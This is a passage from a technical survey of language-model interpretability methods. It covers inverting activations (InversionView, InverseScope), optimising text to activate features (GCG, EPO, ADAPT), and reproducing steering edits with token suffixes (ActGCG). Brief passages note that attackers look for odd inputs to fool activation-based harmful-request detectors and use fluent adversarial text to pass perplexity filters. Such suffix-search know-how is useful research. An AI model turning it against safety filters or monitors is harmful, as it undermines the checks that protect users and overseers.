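The three readings differ in detail but don't contradict each other. They can't if the neighbourhoods are complete, because every text in $N_r$ is also in $N_s$ when $r < s$. Any property shared by all texts in $N_s$ is therefore shared by all texts in $N_r$, so enlarging the radius can remove properties from the reading but can't add any.

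A small radius can make an activation look more informative than it is. In the same model, the states at the plus sign for any two sums in the task are at most 0.0184 apart, so any larger radius covers every possible input. The eight samples closest to the state for 982 + 347 all began with 98, which suggests that the state encodes the first two digits. However, the model made no noticeable use of this information, since its predictions hardly changed when Huang and colleagues replaced the state with its average over the test set.

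### InversionView

The addition task has only 810,000 possible inputs, so a computer can list the whole neighbourhood. This is impossible for ordinary language, so Huang and colleagues sample from the neighbourhood instead. Their method, InversionView, trains a generator on pairs of activations and the inputs that produced them. The generator is a small transformer that writes an input token by token, and its attention layers can use the activation as if it were another token.

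Its training rewards it for reproducing the original input, so ordinary sampling would return too many inputs close to the original. Huang and colleagues therefore add noise to the activation and sample at a higher temperature, which raises the probability of less likely tokens. They then run each sample through the model they are studying and measure how far its activation is from the target. Samples outside the radius are also useful because they show which changes move the activation.

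One of Huang and colleagues' models takes a string, a separator and a letter, and predicts how often the letter occurs in the string. They used a string with three g's to produce target activations at three points in the model, and sampled inputs with activations close to each target. Before the first feed-forward network, some strings with four g's were closer to the target than one with three. After it, only strings with three g's were within the radius of 0.1. In the next layer, the nearby inputs all had the same count but the letter varied, so a string with three c's could also be close to the target. The model had first made the count more prominent and then largely discarded the letter, which was no longer needed for the prediction. Huang and colleagues confirmed how the count passes through the model by activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different input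 to see whether the prediction changes.

In the addition model, the method exposed a fault that explained all of the model's mistakes. Finding the first digit of 365 + 437 requires carrying from the ones to the tens and then from the tens to the hundreds. The activations that the model uses for the first digit contain the hundreds digits and the carry from the tens, but do not reliably contain the carry from the ones. In GPT-2 Small, the samples matched an earlier analysis that took much more work on 23 of 26 attention heads. The largest model studied was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters.

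### InverseScope

Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, replace the sharp boundary with weights that fall with distance. Their generator should produce a text $t$ with a probability

$$P(t) \propto p(t)\; k\big(D(h(t), a^*)\big)$$

where $p(t)$ is how common the text is in the training data and $k$ is a function that is large for small distances and small for large ones.

To train the generator for this, Luo and colleagues add noise to each activation before pairing it with its text. If two texts have similar activations, the noisy versions overlap, so the generator trains on both texts paired with nearly the same vector and learns to produce either. Without noise, it tended to memorise which text belonged to which activation. Because cosine distance ignores length, the researchers also keep the noisy activation's length within 10% of the original's.

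InverseScope also changes how the activation enters the generator, which is a version of GPT-2 Small regardless of which model is being studied. InversionView presents the activation as an extra token, and the existing attention layers have to learn to use it. InverseScope adds separate attention layers to process the activation, called control layers, and a linear map for each place in the studied model that an activation may come from. The control layers' value matrices start at zero, so these layers contribute nothing at first and the generator begins training as an ordinary language model.

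Luo and colleagues measured the share of samples that landed outside the chosen radius. It averaged 10.2% with InversionView and 3.5% with InverseScope, and in the worst case it was 60.5% and 31.7%, respectively. One can discard these samples after running them through the model, so they take up time but don't distort the interpretation.

To measure what stays constant across the samples, a researcher names a property, such as who receives the gift in a sentence, and computes the share of samples in which it has the same value as in the original. Luo and colleagues call this share the feature consistency rate. For a sentence in which Mary gives John a drink, the samples for one attention head of GPT-2 Small kept John as the recipient while the giver, the place and the object varied. The samples for another head kept Mary as the giver. A third head seemed to preserve the drink, which does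 not help predict "John". All nine listed samples within a distance of 0.1 from that head's target activation mentioned a drink, but one at a distance of 0.137 had a kiss instead.

In Gemma 2 2B, they studied prompts that give three words with their translations and then a new word to translate. In the attention outputs of the first 13 layers, neither the pair of languages nor the new word was consistent across samples. In layers 13 to 15 the languages were consistent but the word was not, and from about layer 16 the word was consistent too. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern at layers 12 to 14. These results fit an earlier finding from activation patching. Copying a state from the middle layers of a prompt about translating "lead" into French into a prompt that contains only "black" makes the model answer "noir". Copying a state from a later layer makes it answer "plomb", the French for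 "lead". The samples suggest that the answers differ because the middle layers have received the task but not yet the word.

Another test used prompts that ask for an attribute of something, such as the language or the continent of a city. The samples identified the attribute more accurately than SAE latents did at every layer tested. However, the comparison favours InverseScope, because its generator used the entire state, while the SAE method used only one latent per attribute.

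The September 2025 version of *InverseScope* covered models of up to 7 billion parameters. It was reliable only for inputs of a few tens of tokens, and a person still had to think of the properties to test. The ICML 2026 version covers models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports that the method also works on inputs unlike its training data.

### Distance and effect

The proposal assumes that texts with nearby activations are nearly the same to the model, and this can fail. *Prometheus Mind* (2026), which describes a way to add memory to an existing language model, reports a cosine of 0.99 between the hidden states for "wife" and "brother". With the cosine radius of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small, both words would be in the same neighbourhood, and one would conclude that the state doesn't encode which relative the text is about. Yet the model continues "My wife is"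 and "My brother is" differently. The cause is similar to the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan describe: three shared components account for 86% of the variance among such words. (Huang and colleagues compared the outputs of single attention heads, where the problem may be smaller than in whole hidden states.)

Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine helps because it removes what all texts share. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The subtraction may still leave what all words for relatives share, so *Prometheus Mind* uses a learned projection.

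Moving an activation the same distance can change the model's output a lot or hardly at all, and even a well-chosen distance measure doesn't capture this difference. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the first-layer states at the end of two prompts, moved in small steps along the straight line between them, and recorded the model's output at each step. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the output of a small Qwen2 model hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. They saw similar results in several other model families, though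 not in Gemma.

The neighbourhood could end where such a jump in the output occurs, so its boundary wouldn't depend on an analyst's judgement. The neighbourhood would no longer be a ball with one radius, because the jump may come sooner in some directions than in others. The boundary would also reflect only the next prediction, although the model may use the same state when it processes later tokens.

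The analyst currently chooses the radius. Huang and colleagues vary it until the samples show a coherent concept, which makes it easy to stop at the radius that supports a favoured interpretation. Their patching experiments guard against this, since an interpretation chosen for its neatness would often fail them. Another safeguard is to report the range of radii over which an interpretation holds. For one attention head, Luo and colleagues found that texts at any distance below 0.2 were very likely to share the recipient, so a radius of 0.1 would lead to the same conclusion as 0.15.

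### Texts that the generator never writes

A property can look constant across a sample because all the generator's training texts had it. Luo and colleagues trained their generator for the gift sentences only on gift sentences, so every sample for every attention head describes somebody giving something to somebody. That shared property reveals nothing about any of the heads. A property is informative only if it holds near the target and varies farther away.

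The number of samples also matters. If a share $q$ of the generator's output within the radius lacks some property, the chance that $n$ independent samples all have it is $(1-q)^n$. If all 20 samples have the property, $q$ could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 samples, the limit falls to 3%. These limits apply only to what the generator writes, which may not represent the neighbourhood.

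Huang and colleagues tested whether the generator gives unusually low probability to any input whose activation lies close to the target. They used the addition task and computed the probability of all 810,000 sums for each of eight target activations. No sum within the radius had an unusually low probability. The test covered only well-formed sums, not strings such as "+9=+", and no complete list of inputs exists for English. InverseScope's formula excludes odd texts because $p(t)$ is close to zero for gibberish, however close its activation is to the target.

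Work on images and sound suggests that odd inputs of this kind are plentiful. A model metamer is an input optimised to produce the same activation as a reference input while differing from it in content. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues on more than a dozen vision networks. People could recognise some of the metamers for early layers, but those for deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them into 16 categories barely better than chance. A patch of noise can therefore have nearly the same activation as a picture of a dog, so inputs with similar activations don't always share content. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that images optimised to match several networks at once can look natural, so much of the strangeness is probably specific to individual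 networks.

Models rarely receive odd inputs, so a researcher who wants to know what a state contributes when the model reads ordinary prose can reasonably sample only ordinary prose, but should report that restriction. Someone who wants to use the state to detect harmful requests needs to know about the odd inputs, because an attacker will look for them.

Training the generator differently only partly fills the gap. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) reward a generator for how close its text's activation is to the target, whether or not the text resembles the original. The generator got closer to unseen targets than GCG did, but it still writes fluent text and tends to repeat itself. Eight samples for an SAE feature amounted to 2.2 distinct texts by a standard measure of diversity, compared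 with 2.9 for passages from a text collection. A repetitive set of samples makes too many properties look constant. De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that even with a close match to the target, coverage may be limited or the interpretation may be wrong.

### What token search could add

GCG doesn't need its texts to be likely, so it can try texts that a generator is unlikely to produce. Its most direct use would be searching for counterexamples. Suppose a hundred samples suggest that a state encodes "the next word is French". A researcher could start from a sentence about Germany, forbid every token that refers to France or its language, and use GCG to minimise the distance to the target. Huang and colleagues already design possible counterexamples to their own hypotheses, all of which turned out to lie outside the neighbourhood. A search would try many thousands more, including some that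 nobody would think of.

If the search finds a readable sentence within the radius, the proposed reading is wrong or too narrow. If it finds gibberish, either the model may treat the gibberish like the original, or the distance may have missed a difference that the model uses. The researcher can distinguish these cases by patching, which means replacing the original state with the one from the gibberish and checking whether the model still predicts "French". A search that finds nothing supports the reading only as far as the search is reliable. The researcher can estimate its reliability by hiding a few known members of the neighbourhood and checking whether the search finds texts that are equally close.

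Token search could also start from one of the samples and look for other texts in the neighbourhood. It would replace one token at a time and accept any replacement that keeps the text within the radius, even if the distance grows. Every text it accepts is in the neighbourhood, and the tokens with the fewest accepted replacements are the ones the activation depends on most. This search can't reach a group of texts if getting there requires changing several tokens at once, but a generator can, so each sample would give the search a new starting point.

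## Finding text that strongly activates a feature

Searching for the text that most strongly activates a feature usually produces gibberish if activation is the only criterion. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran GCG on 64 directions, the resulting texts had a mean cross-entropy of 13.2 per token, about the same as for random tokens.

To avoid this, Thompson and colleagues developed evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) in 2024, a version of GCG that also rewards fluency. Graham and colleagues later tried the same evolutionary search on passwords.

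### Trading activation for fluency

EPO subtracts a penalty for improbable text from the activation. If a language model gives token $t_i$ the probability $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ after the tokens before it, the cross-entropy of a text of $n$ tokens is

$$C(t) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

and EPO looks for the text that maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t)$$

The search accepts a loss of up to $\lambda$ in activation for each reduction of 1 in cross-entropy. When the weight $\lambda$ is zero, the search optimizes only the activation, as in GCG. These experiments used Pythia-12B to compute both the activations and the probabilities. Fluency can be measured with a different model if it uses the same tokenizer, and Thompson and colleagues found that using larger models for this led to texts that were easier to understand.

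No single weight suits every feature, partly because activations come on different scales. EPO therefore uses eight weights between 0.1 and 10 and keeps the best text for each. The effect is visible in three texts that it found for a neuron in layer 27:

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | $L_{0.1}$ | $L_1$ | $L_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 3.21 | −0.43 | −3.32 | **−32.2** |
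| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.30 | **−0.98** | −33.7 |
| naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.52 | 7.09 | **3.81** | −2.57 | −66.4 |

Each text is the best of the three for one of the weights. None is both more fluent and more strongly activating than another, so all three lie on the Pareto frontier. The researcher gets the whole frontier at the end of a run and can then decide how much fluency to give up for stronger activation.

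Neighbouring texts on the frontier often differ by a single token, so comparing them helps isolate that token's effect on the activation. The same run found "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m", with an activation of 2.27. It differs from the first text in the table only in its last token, so the neuron must be responding to the fragment "m", at least in this context.

A run has four steps:

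1. Start with eight texts of 12 random tokens, one for each weight.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of its own $L_\lambda$, shortlist 512 tokens per position, and make 32 copies with one token replaced.
3. Pool the 256 copies and choose the best one for each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 300 rounds, restarting from a single text every 30 rounds to escape local minima.

If one copy is the best for several weights, it takes several of the eight places. Requiring a different copy in each place worked much worse. A run tests about 77,000 texts and took about 200 seconds on one GPU.

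### What 60 runs revealed about one neuron

The best activation found for the "example" neuron in layer 10 varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs. When Thompson and colleagues counted only texts with a cross-entropy below 5, the best activation per run ranged from 0 to 8.6. For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. So some runs found no readable text that activated the neuron, while others found readable text that activated it nearly as strongly as the best text from any run.

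The texts that activated the neuron strongly had endings such as these:

| End of the text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| , so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| , for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| , example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |

Misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample" also activate the neuron strongly. People make such mistakes, but a researcher would have to scan a great deal of text to find them. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's results with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most among 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is ordinary for text of this length, EPO's activations were 1 to 1.5 higher than the passages'.

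Other triggers combine phrases that a writer would use one at a time. In a post about the method, Thompson and colleagues report that the neuron responds strongly to "f. example", "f.ex." and "i.e", and even more strongly to "example f.ie.", which probably never appeared in the model's training data. They take this as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more when more than one is present. This would be hard to discover from ordinary text, which rarely contains two of these phrases side by side.

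The words before the ending also affect the activation, since two texts in the table end with "So for example" but have activations of 7.34 and 10.13. Several of the texts that Thompson and colleagues list mention a percentage, a price or a frequency, so the neuron may respond to quantities as well as to examples. Replacing the word "percent" in a few of them would be an easy way to test this.

Thompson and colleagues run such tests systematically by replacing each token in turn with 32 alternatives and recording how far the activation falls. If even the best alternative causes a large fall, the activation depends on that exact token. If only the worst one does, many tokens would work equally well in that position. In the texts they examined, a neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 depended more on earlier ones.

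Text that strongly activates a neuron doesn't always show what the neuron responds to. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO produced texts with activations above the corpus maximum of 4.6. The texts contained words like "nodal" and "modules", numbered list items and the word "depending", but Thompson and colleagues couldn't say what these had in common.

### Random directions

A neuron might happen to be easy to activate, so Thompson and colleagues also tested EPO on directions chosen at random, 50 in each of seven layers. For each direction, they compared the best text from EPO with the best of 1,024 random texts and the best passage in 100 million tokens of the Pile. Because some directions are easier to align with than others, they measured every score in standard deviations above the average for random texts.

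EPO reached the highest scores when any text was allowed. When its texts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the Pile's average, the corpus passages scored slightly higher. The best score among texts about as fluent as the Pile was three standard deviations below EPO's highest.

On these directions, EPO did better than the corpus only with text that nobody would write. This is still a respectable result, because the search starts from random tokens and has to reach English, while every passage in the corpus is already fluent.

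Whether EPO or a corpus scan takes less compute depends on how many features one wants to study. For each direction, EPO processes 77,000 texts of 12 tokens, or about 0.9 million tokens, which is less than 1% of what the corpus scan processed. But a single scan serves all 350 directions, so it uses fewer than 300,000 tokens per direction. If we ignore the compute needed for gradients, EPO takes less compute than the scan for up to about 108 directions and more beyond that. EPO therefore makes sense for studying one puzzling feature but not for labeling all the latents of an SAE.

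### ContextBench

SAE latents are a more promising target than random directions because each is supposed to have a meaning. The SAE part of ContextBench contains 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Graham and colleagues chose them to vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they fire on single tokens or throughout a passage. They excluded latents that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. Their published comparison of search methods covers the 102 latents from Gemma.

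Each search started from three snippets of web text and ran for 150 steps, with texts of 36 tokens. Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted, and each method's score was the highest activation among them. The lower limit excludes texts that repeat the same word, and the upper limit is meant to exclude gibberish. To check that cross-entropy is a reasonable measure of fluency, Graham and colleagues had five people rate the fluency of 80 texts from another of their tasks. The rank correlation between their ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.94.

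EPO beat the maximally activating examples on 95.1% of latents, GCG on 92.4%, and GPT-4o on 97.3%, even though GPT-4o was given each latent's description and strongest corpus passages. The two extensions that add a second language model did slightly better than plain EPO. The LLaDA version beat plain EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%. The GPT-4o version won on 57% and lost on 38%, a narrower lead that could be due to chance.

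The upper limit on cross-entropy, 9, is lenient. It allows text whose tokens are, on average, about as hard to predict as a random choice among 8,100 options. A text that begins "Longlowball in percent apart used number" would fall well under it by Pythia's estimate. The limit was 6 on random directions, where EPO lost its advantage over the corpus. The looser limit probably explains part of why EPO did much better here. EPO may also have done better because a latent, unlike most random directions, often has a few specific triggers that a search can pack into one text.

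How far EPO beat the corpus is less certain than how often. Its texts within the range averaged 3.1 times the highest activation recorded in the corpus. But one corpus passage scored 35 times the recorded maximum, so that maximum must be wrong for at least one latent. A wrong maximum distorts the average but not the win rates, because it scales every method's scores for that latent by the same factor.

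Two individual latents are more useful for interpretation than the averages. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents, gives each one an automatically generated description. The description of one of the two was misleading, because the latent fired mostly on the number "1". GPT-4o followed the description and wrote texts that barely activated the latent. The EPO-based searches don't use the description, so its error didn't affect them, and they found texts that activated the latent strongly.

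The other latent's strongest corpus passages suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the searches found text that activated it more strongly by naming famous people from the past. Cardoso and colleagues explain why this can happen. If two properties usually occur together in a corpus, its passages can't show which of them the latent responds to. A search can separate them because it can also try combinations that nobody has written.

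### ADAPT

EPO modifies GCG to get more readable text. Cardoso and colleagues were more concerned with the local minima where both methods get stuck, and they designed a two-stage method, ADAPT, to avoid them.

ADAPT first builds texts with three separate beam searches, which occasionally insert a token in the middle of a text. It keeps the best texts from any round, so some may be shorter than the target length of ten tokens.

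The second stage improves these texts for 25 steps. At each step, ADAPT randomly chooses whether to take replacement tokens from the gradient, as in GCG, or from the model's predictions, which supply tokens that the gradient ranks too low. ADAPT always keeps the two best texts of each group. It fills the remaining places with the texts that improved most on their group's previous best, so a group that is behind can still gain places by improving. No group can take more than twice its share of these places.

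ADAPT also penalises improbable text, but it phases the penalty in. At step $t$ the weight is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

where $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the step at which the weight reaches half its maximum and $s$ controls how suddenly it rises. Early on, the search can pass through gibberish almost freely. Later, it has to give up some activation for fluency, though a researcher can set a threshold below which a text incurs no penalty.

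Cardoso and colleagues' comparison of GCG and beam search on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B also included ADAPT and EPO. They chose 81 latents from each of six layers, using the same three selection properties as Graham and colleagues. They scored each method by the highest activation it reached, regardless of how odd the text was. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of latents, EPO on 78.6% and beam search on 84.0%. It did at least as well as every other method in all six layers.

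The number of texts tested can't be the main reason ADAPT won. Its three beam searches alone go through roughly 26,000 candidates, while GCG tested only about 9,600 if its 32 copies per step were for each of its six texts. But plain beam search tested about 41,000 and did worst against ADAPT. Combining the two stages seems to matter more, although these results don't separate its effect from that of keeping the groups apart.

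### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents. Graham and colleagues, using the same model, found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues have since run a third comparison. Differences in set-up explain most of the disagreement.

| Test | GCG | EPO | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | One text per run | Eight texts per run | Activation, at a cross-entropy of 3 to 9 | EPO ahead on 92.4% |
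| Cardoso and colleagues | Six independent texts | Six texts competing for places | Activation alone | GCG ahead on 63.2% |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues | One text, 512 tests per step | A population of texts | Alignment alone | GCG ahead by 0.034 |

The fluency limit puts GCG at a disadvantage. In ContextBench, only 124 of GCG's 306 texts fell within the range, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. GCG had no valid text for 22 of the 102 latents, and the 92.4% figure excludes those latents.

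But the limit can't be the only reason. Without it, EPO's texts still averaged 3.3 times the corpus maximum, compared with 2.2 times for GCG's. When Graham and colleagues targeted a latent's average activation over all tokens instead of its highest activation in the text, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the limit in place.

The other reason is that the tests divided the computation differently. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as a version of EPO with one text instead of eight. If each text had the same number of copies per step, EPO tested eight times as many candidates. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent attempts and counted only the best. Single runs can end at very different activations, so the best of six is likely to be far better than a typical one.

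EPO also had six texts in Cardoso and colleagues' test, but these don't amount to six attempts because they compete for the same places. Their fluency weights ranged from 0.1 to 15, so only some were optimized mainly for activation. Cardoso and colleagues point out this imbalance themselves and compare EPO to a single GCG run that uses extra computation to explore fluent variants.

In the third test, GCG worked on a single text but had 512 candidates per step. It then led EPO by only 0.034 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.067). EPO's texts were far more fluent, with a mean cross-entropy of 4.9 compared with 13.2 for GCG's, but EPO took 3.4 times as much computation, mostly because it calculates the probability of every candidate text.

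Together, the three tests give no reason to think that EPO finds stronger or weaker activations than GCG. EPO takes more compute and returns more readable text. A researcher who only wants the strongest activation would do better to run GCG several times from different starting points, or to use ADAPT.

### Whether fluent text is more informative

Whether EPO is worth the extra computation depends on what fluency is useful for. Graham and colleagues give four reasons to want fluent texts: they are more likely to occur when people use the model, they are harder to detect, they reveal more about the model's mechanisms, and they represent patterns that generalise better. The first two matter to someone looking for inputs that could cause trouble in practice, since users rarely type strings like "Thedate*KKril%)". The other two concern interpretation, which the benchmark doesn't test directly.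 It measures how strongly a text activates a latent and how fluent the text is, but not how much a reader learns from it.

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that the reasons for wanting fluency in attacks on chatbots carry over to features. Attackers need fluent text partly to get past filters that block improbable input, but a researcher trying to activate an SAE latent faces no such filter. An attack can also succeed in many ways, whereas a researcher searching for text that activates a latent specifies exactly which part of the model must respond. Cardoso and colleagues still think a fluency penalty might help, either by steering the search away from local minima where the text is gibberish or by making the results easier to interpret.

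To test the first idea, they ran GCG with an added penalty on 50 mostly difficult latents, using weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Activations fell as the weight rose, so the penalty hindered the search rather than guiding it.

For the second, three raters (one of them an author of the paper) judged texts for 60 latents, the same 50 plus ten on which the search had exceeded the corpus maximum. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation, the strongest corpus passages and three texts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of weight 1, and ADAPT. They scored each text from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the passages). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

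For plain GCG, texts with stronger activations were rated clearer, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all the texts that exceeded the corpus maximum were interpretable, even though GCG doesn't require fluent text. At lower activations, the relationship was less clear. Adding the penalty did not significantly improve the ratings, but ADAPT's texts were rated significantly higher than GCG's.

These ratings are good evidence that gibberish can be legible, but they are weaker evidence against a fluency penalty than they seem. The 50 difficult latents came from the last three of the six layers, where activations tend to be largest. With a penalty of weight 1, lowering cross-entropy from 13 to 5 improves the search objective by only 8 units. For a latent with an activation of 100, that offsets at most an 8% loss of activation, so the search would often keep the gibberish. A heavier penalty might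 have made the texts clearer, or it might have reduced activation so much that they became less clear.

ADAPT's higher ratings don't resolve the question either. Its texts could be clearer because they activate the latents more strongly, or because the search starts from likely tokens and applies a penalty of up to 3 in its later steps. The raters also knew what each latent was supposed to detect, and it is easier to recognise a pattern in "Stark magnet" after reading that the latent is about magnets. Readable text would be most useful for unlabelled features, where a researcher has no such description.

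Searches on other targets gave results consistent with the ratings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* used GCG to find answers that a reward model scores highly, and many of them were ungrammatical. For a question about the best thing ever, the model gave its top score to an answer that included "authentic Love" and "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Nobody would write this, but it is fairly obvious what the model rewards.

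Fluent text can be uninformative. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find prompts that make models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They computed a direction for sycophancy from contrasting examples and searched for eight-token texts that move the hidden state away from it. For Llama 3.1, one result was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". The text is readable, but it is not clear from reading it why it should make a model more willing to disagree.

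Using the gradient made these searches much more effective, unlike in the CLIP experiments by Williams and colleagues. Without an added prompt, Llama 3.1 gave the sycophantic answer 72.5% of the time. Prompts found with random swaps reduced this to 68.0%, and prompts found with the gradient reduced it to 49.9%, close to the 50% that Saini and colleagues regard as neutral.

The most effective prompts were often fragments in several languages. Saini and colleagues got more readable ones by changing the starting point rather than the penalty. When they began with "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." instead of random tokens, the search returned "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the rate of unwanted answers fell from 71.2% to 51.7%. The result is easy to read because most of it came from the starting sentence. It is a poor guide to what the direction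 represents, because the researchers supplied the idea of correcting misconceptions and the search may have changed only the part that the model responds to.

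## Reproducing an activation that was edited by hand

Researchers often edit hidden states, usually by adding a steering vector. Unlike a state recorded from a real text, an edited state may be unreachable, meaning that no text produces it. Even a perfect search can then only come close to it.

### Finitely many texts in a continuous space

A model accepts only finitely many texts, but its space of internal states is continuous, so for almost every state in that space, no text produces it exactly. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, compares the number of bits in a token with the number in a hidden state. Pythia-70M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one token takes about 16 bits. A hidden state has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, which is about as many as in 500 tokens.

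Fort also compared two ways to make a model continue with a random string: freely changing a token's vector and replacing input tokens. Changing a single token's vector just after the embedding step could determine about 24 tokens of output in Pythia-70M and over 100 in Pythia-1.4B. With token replacement, it took about eight new input tokens to determine each output token in Pythia-70M.

Counting alone can't show that a particular state is out of reach, because long texts outnumber the rounded states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, instead extend the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. Let $\tilde h_i(t)$ be the state at position $i$ of text $t$ when a steering vector $v$ is added at every position. They prove that

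$$P\big[\tilde h_i(t) = h_k(t')\big] = 0$$

for any text $t'$ and position $k$, if the model's initial parameters and $v$ both come from distributions with a density. The proof repeats the argument for injectivity with $v$ as an additional variable. It needs one choice of parameters and $v$ for which the two states differ. Setting $v$ to zero leaves two ordinary states, and Nikolaou and colleagues had already found suitable parameters for those.

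In practice, people don't usually draw steering vectors at random. They take the average state of one set of texts, such as German ones, and subtract the average state of another. Adding the resulting vector to a state could produce a reachable state. For example, if each set held a single text, with states $h(A)$ and $h(B)$, adding $h(A) - h(B)$ to $h(B)$ would give exactly $h(A)$. Mishra and colleagues prove that the probability of such a match is again zero if each set has at least two texts, the texts differ in length, and no position holds the same token in every text of a set. Chat prompts break the last condition as stated, because they all begin with the same template tokens, though the proof could probably be adapted. Someone could still choose a vector that turns one text's state into another's, but the two sequences of states would almost surely differ at the next token.

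The theorem rules out only an exact match and doesn't limit how close a text's activation can be to the edited one. Like the original theorem, it doesn't cover rounded numbers.

### Similar states and similar behaviour

Mishra and colleagues ran SIPIT, the token-by-token search, on steered states from three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from unedited states, but with steered states it found no match for even the first token of any prompt. This failure was almost certain in advance because the state at the first position depends only on the first token, so it can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

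A second, more informative test accepted the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the original prompt, word for word, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. So the closest text found to a steered state can still lack the change that steering made. If the edit adds $\alpha v$ to a state, the original prompt's state is at a distance of $\alpha \lVert v \rVert$ from the target. A search has reproduced part of the edit only if it finds text whose state is much closer to the target than that.

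A prompt can also produce similar behaviour without producing similar states. In the Llama model, prompts with 32 or 64 examples of the steered behaviour began to elicit it, but the states were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. When told to copy a steered response, the model did so verbatim, but its states still didn't match.

This limits what one can infer from theories that treat prompting and steering as equivalent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes both as ways of shifting a model's belief in a concept. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, steering changes the prior and in-context examples add evidence. This account may predict behaviour well even if the two methods produce different internal states.

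One difference is that prompts shift the state by different amounts at different tokens, whereas common steering methods add the same vector at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic and found that the state moved a great deal at some tokens of its response and barely at all at others.

Finding an edit that reproduces the effect of text is easier than the reverse, because the edit can be any vector. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives conditions under which changing the state of one existing token has exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. The change can alter both how much attention the existing token receives and what information it passes on. The proof covers a single head and holds the rest of the context fixed, so it doesn't establish an equivalence for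 the whole model.

### A suffix in place of a steering vector

Akar's method, ActGCG, settles for a near match and edits only a few positions. In its main experiment, the aim is to make a model answer English prompts in German:

1. Collect German prompts with German answers, and the same material in English. At each of four layers, subtract the average English state from the average German one to get a vector $v_l$.
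2. Run a new English prompt without a suffix. At the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, add $2v_l$ to the states and record the results as targets.
3. Use GCG to find a 20-token suffix that minimises the squared distance to the targets, summed over positions and layers. The search starts from a row of x's and runs for 250 steps, with 512 candidates per step.
4. Generate an answer with the suffix in place and no editing, and check its language with a detection program.

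The edit ends before the response begins, whereas many steering methods continue throughout it. But Zhu and Zhu found, across four models and five tasks, that steering for a short span, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering every token.

The results for Gemma 2 2B on 30 prompts were:

| Method | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| Steering vector added directly | 90.0% |
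| ActGCG suffix | 86.7% |
| Cosine loss, read at all the template tokens | 53.3% |
| Cosine loss, read at the last prompt token | 40.0% |
| GCG with a fixed German opening as its target | 36.7% |

The suffix worked for one fewer prompt out of 30 than the vector it imitates. The last row comes from ordinary GCG, which searched for a suffix that makes the model begin with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). Its low score may be partly due to the choice of phrase, since Akar tried only one. The score also depends on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GCG worked for 83.3% of prompts and ActGCG for 96.7%.

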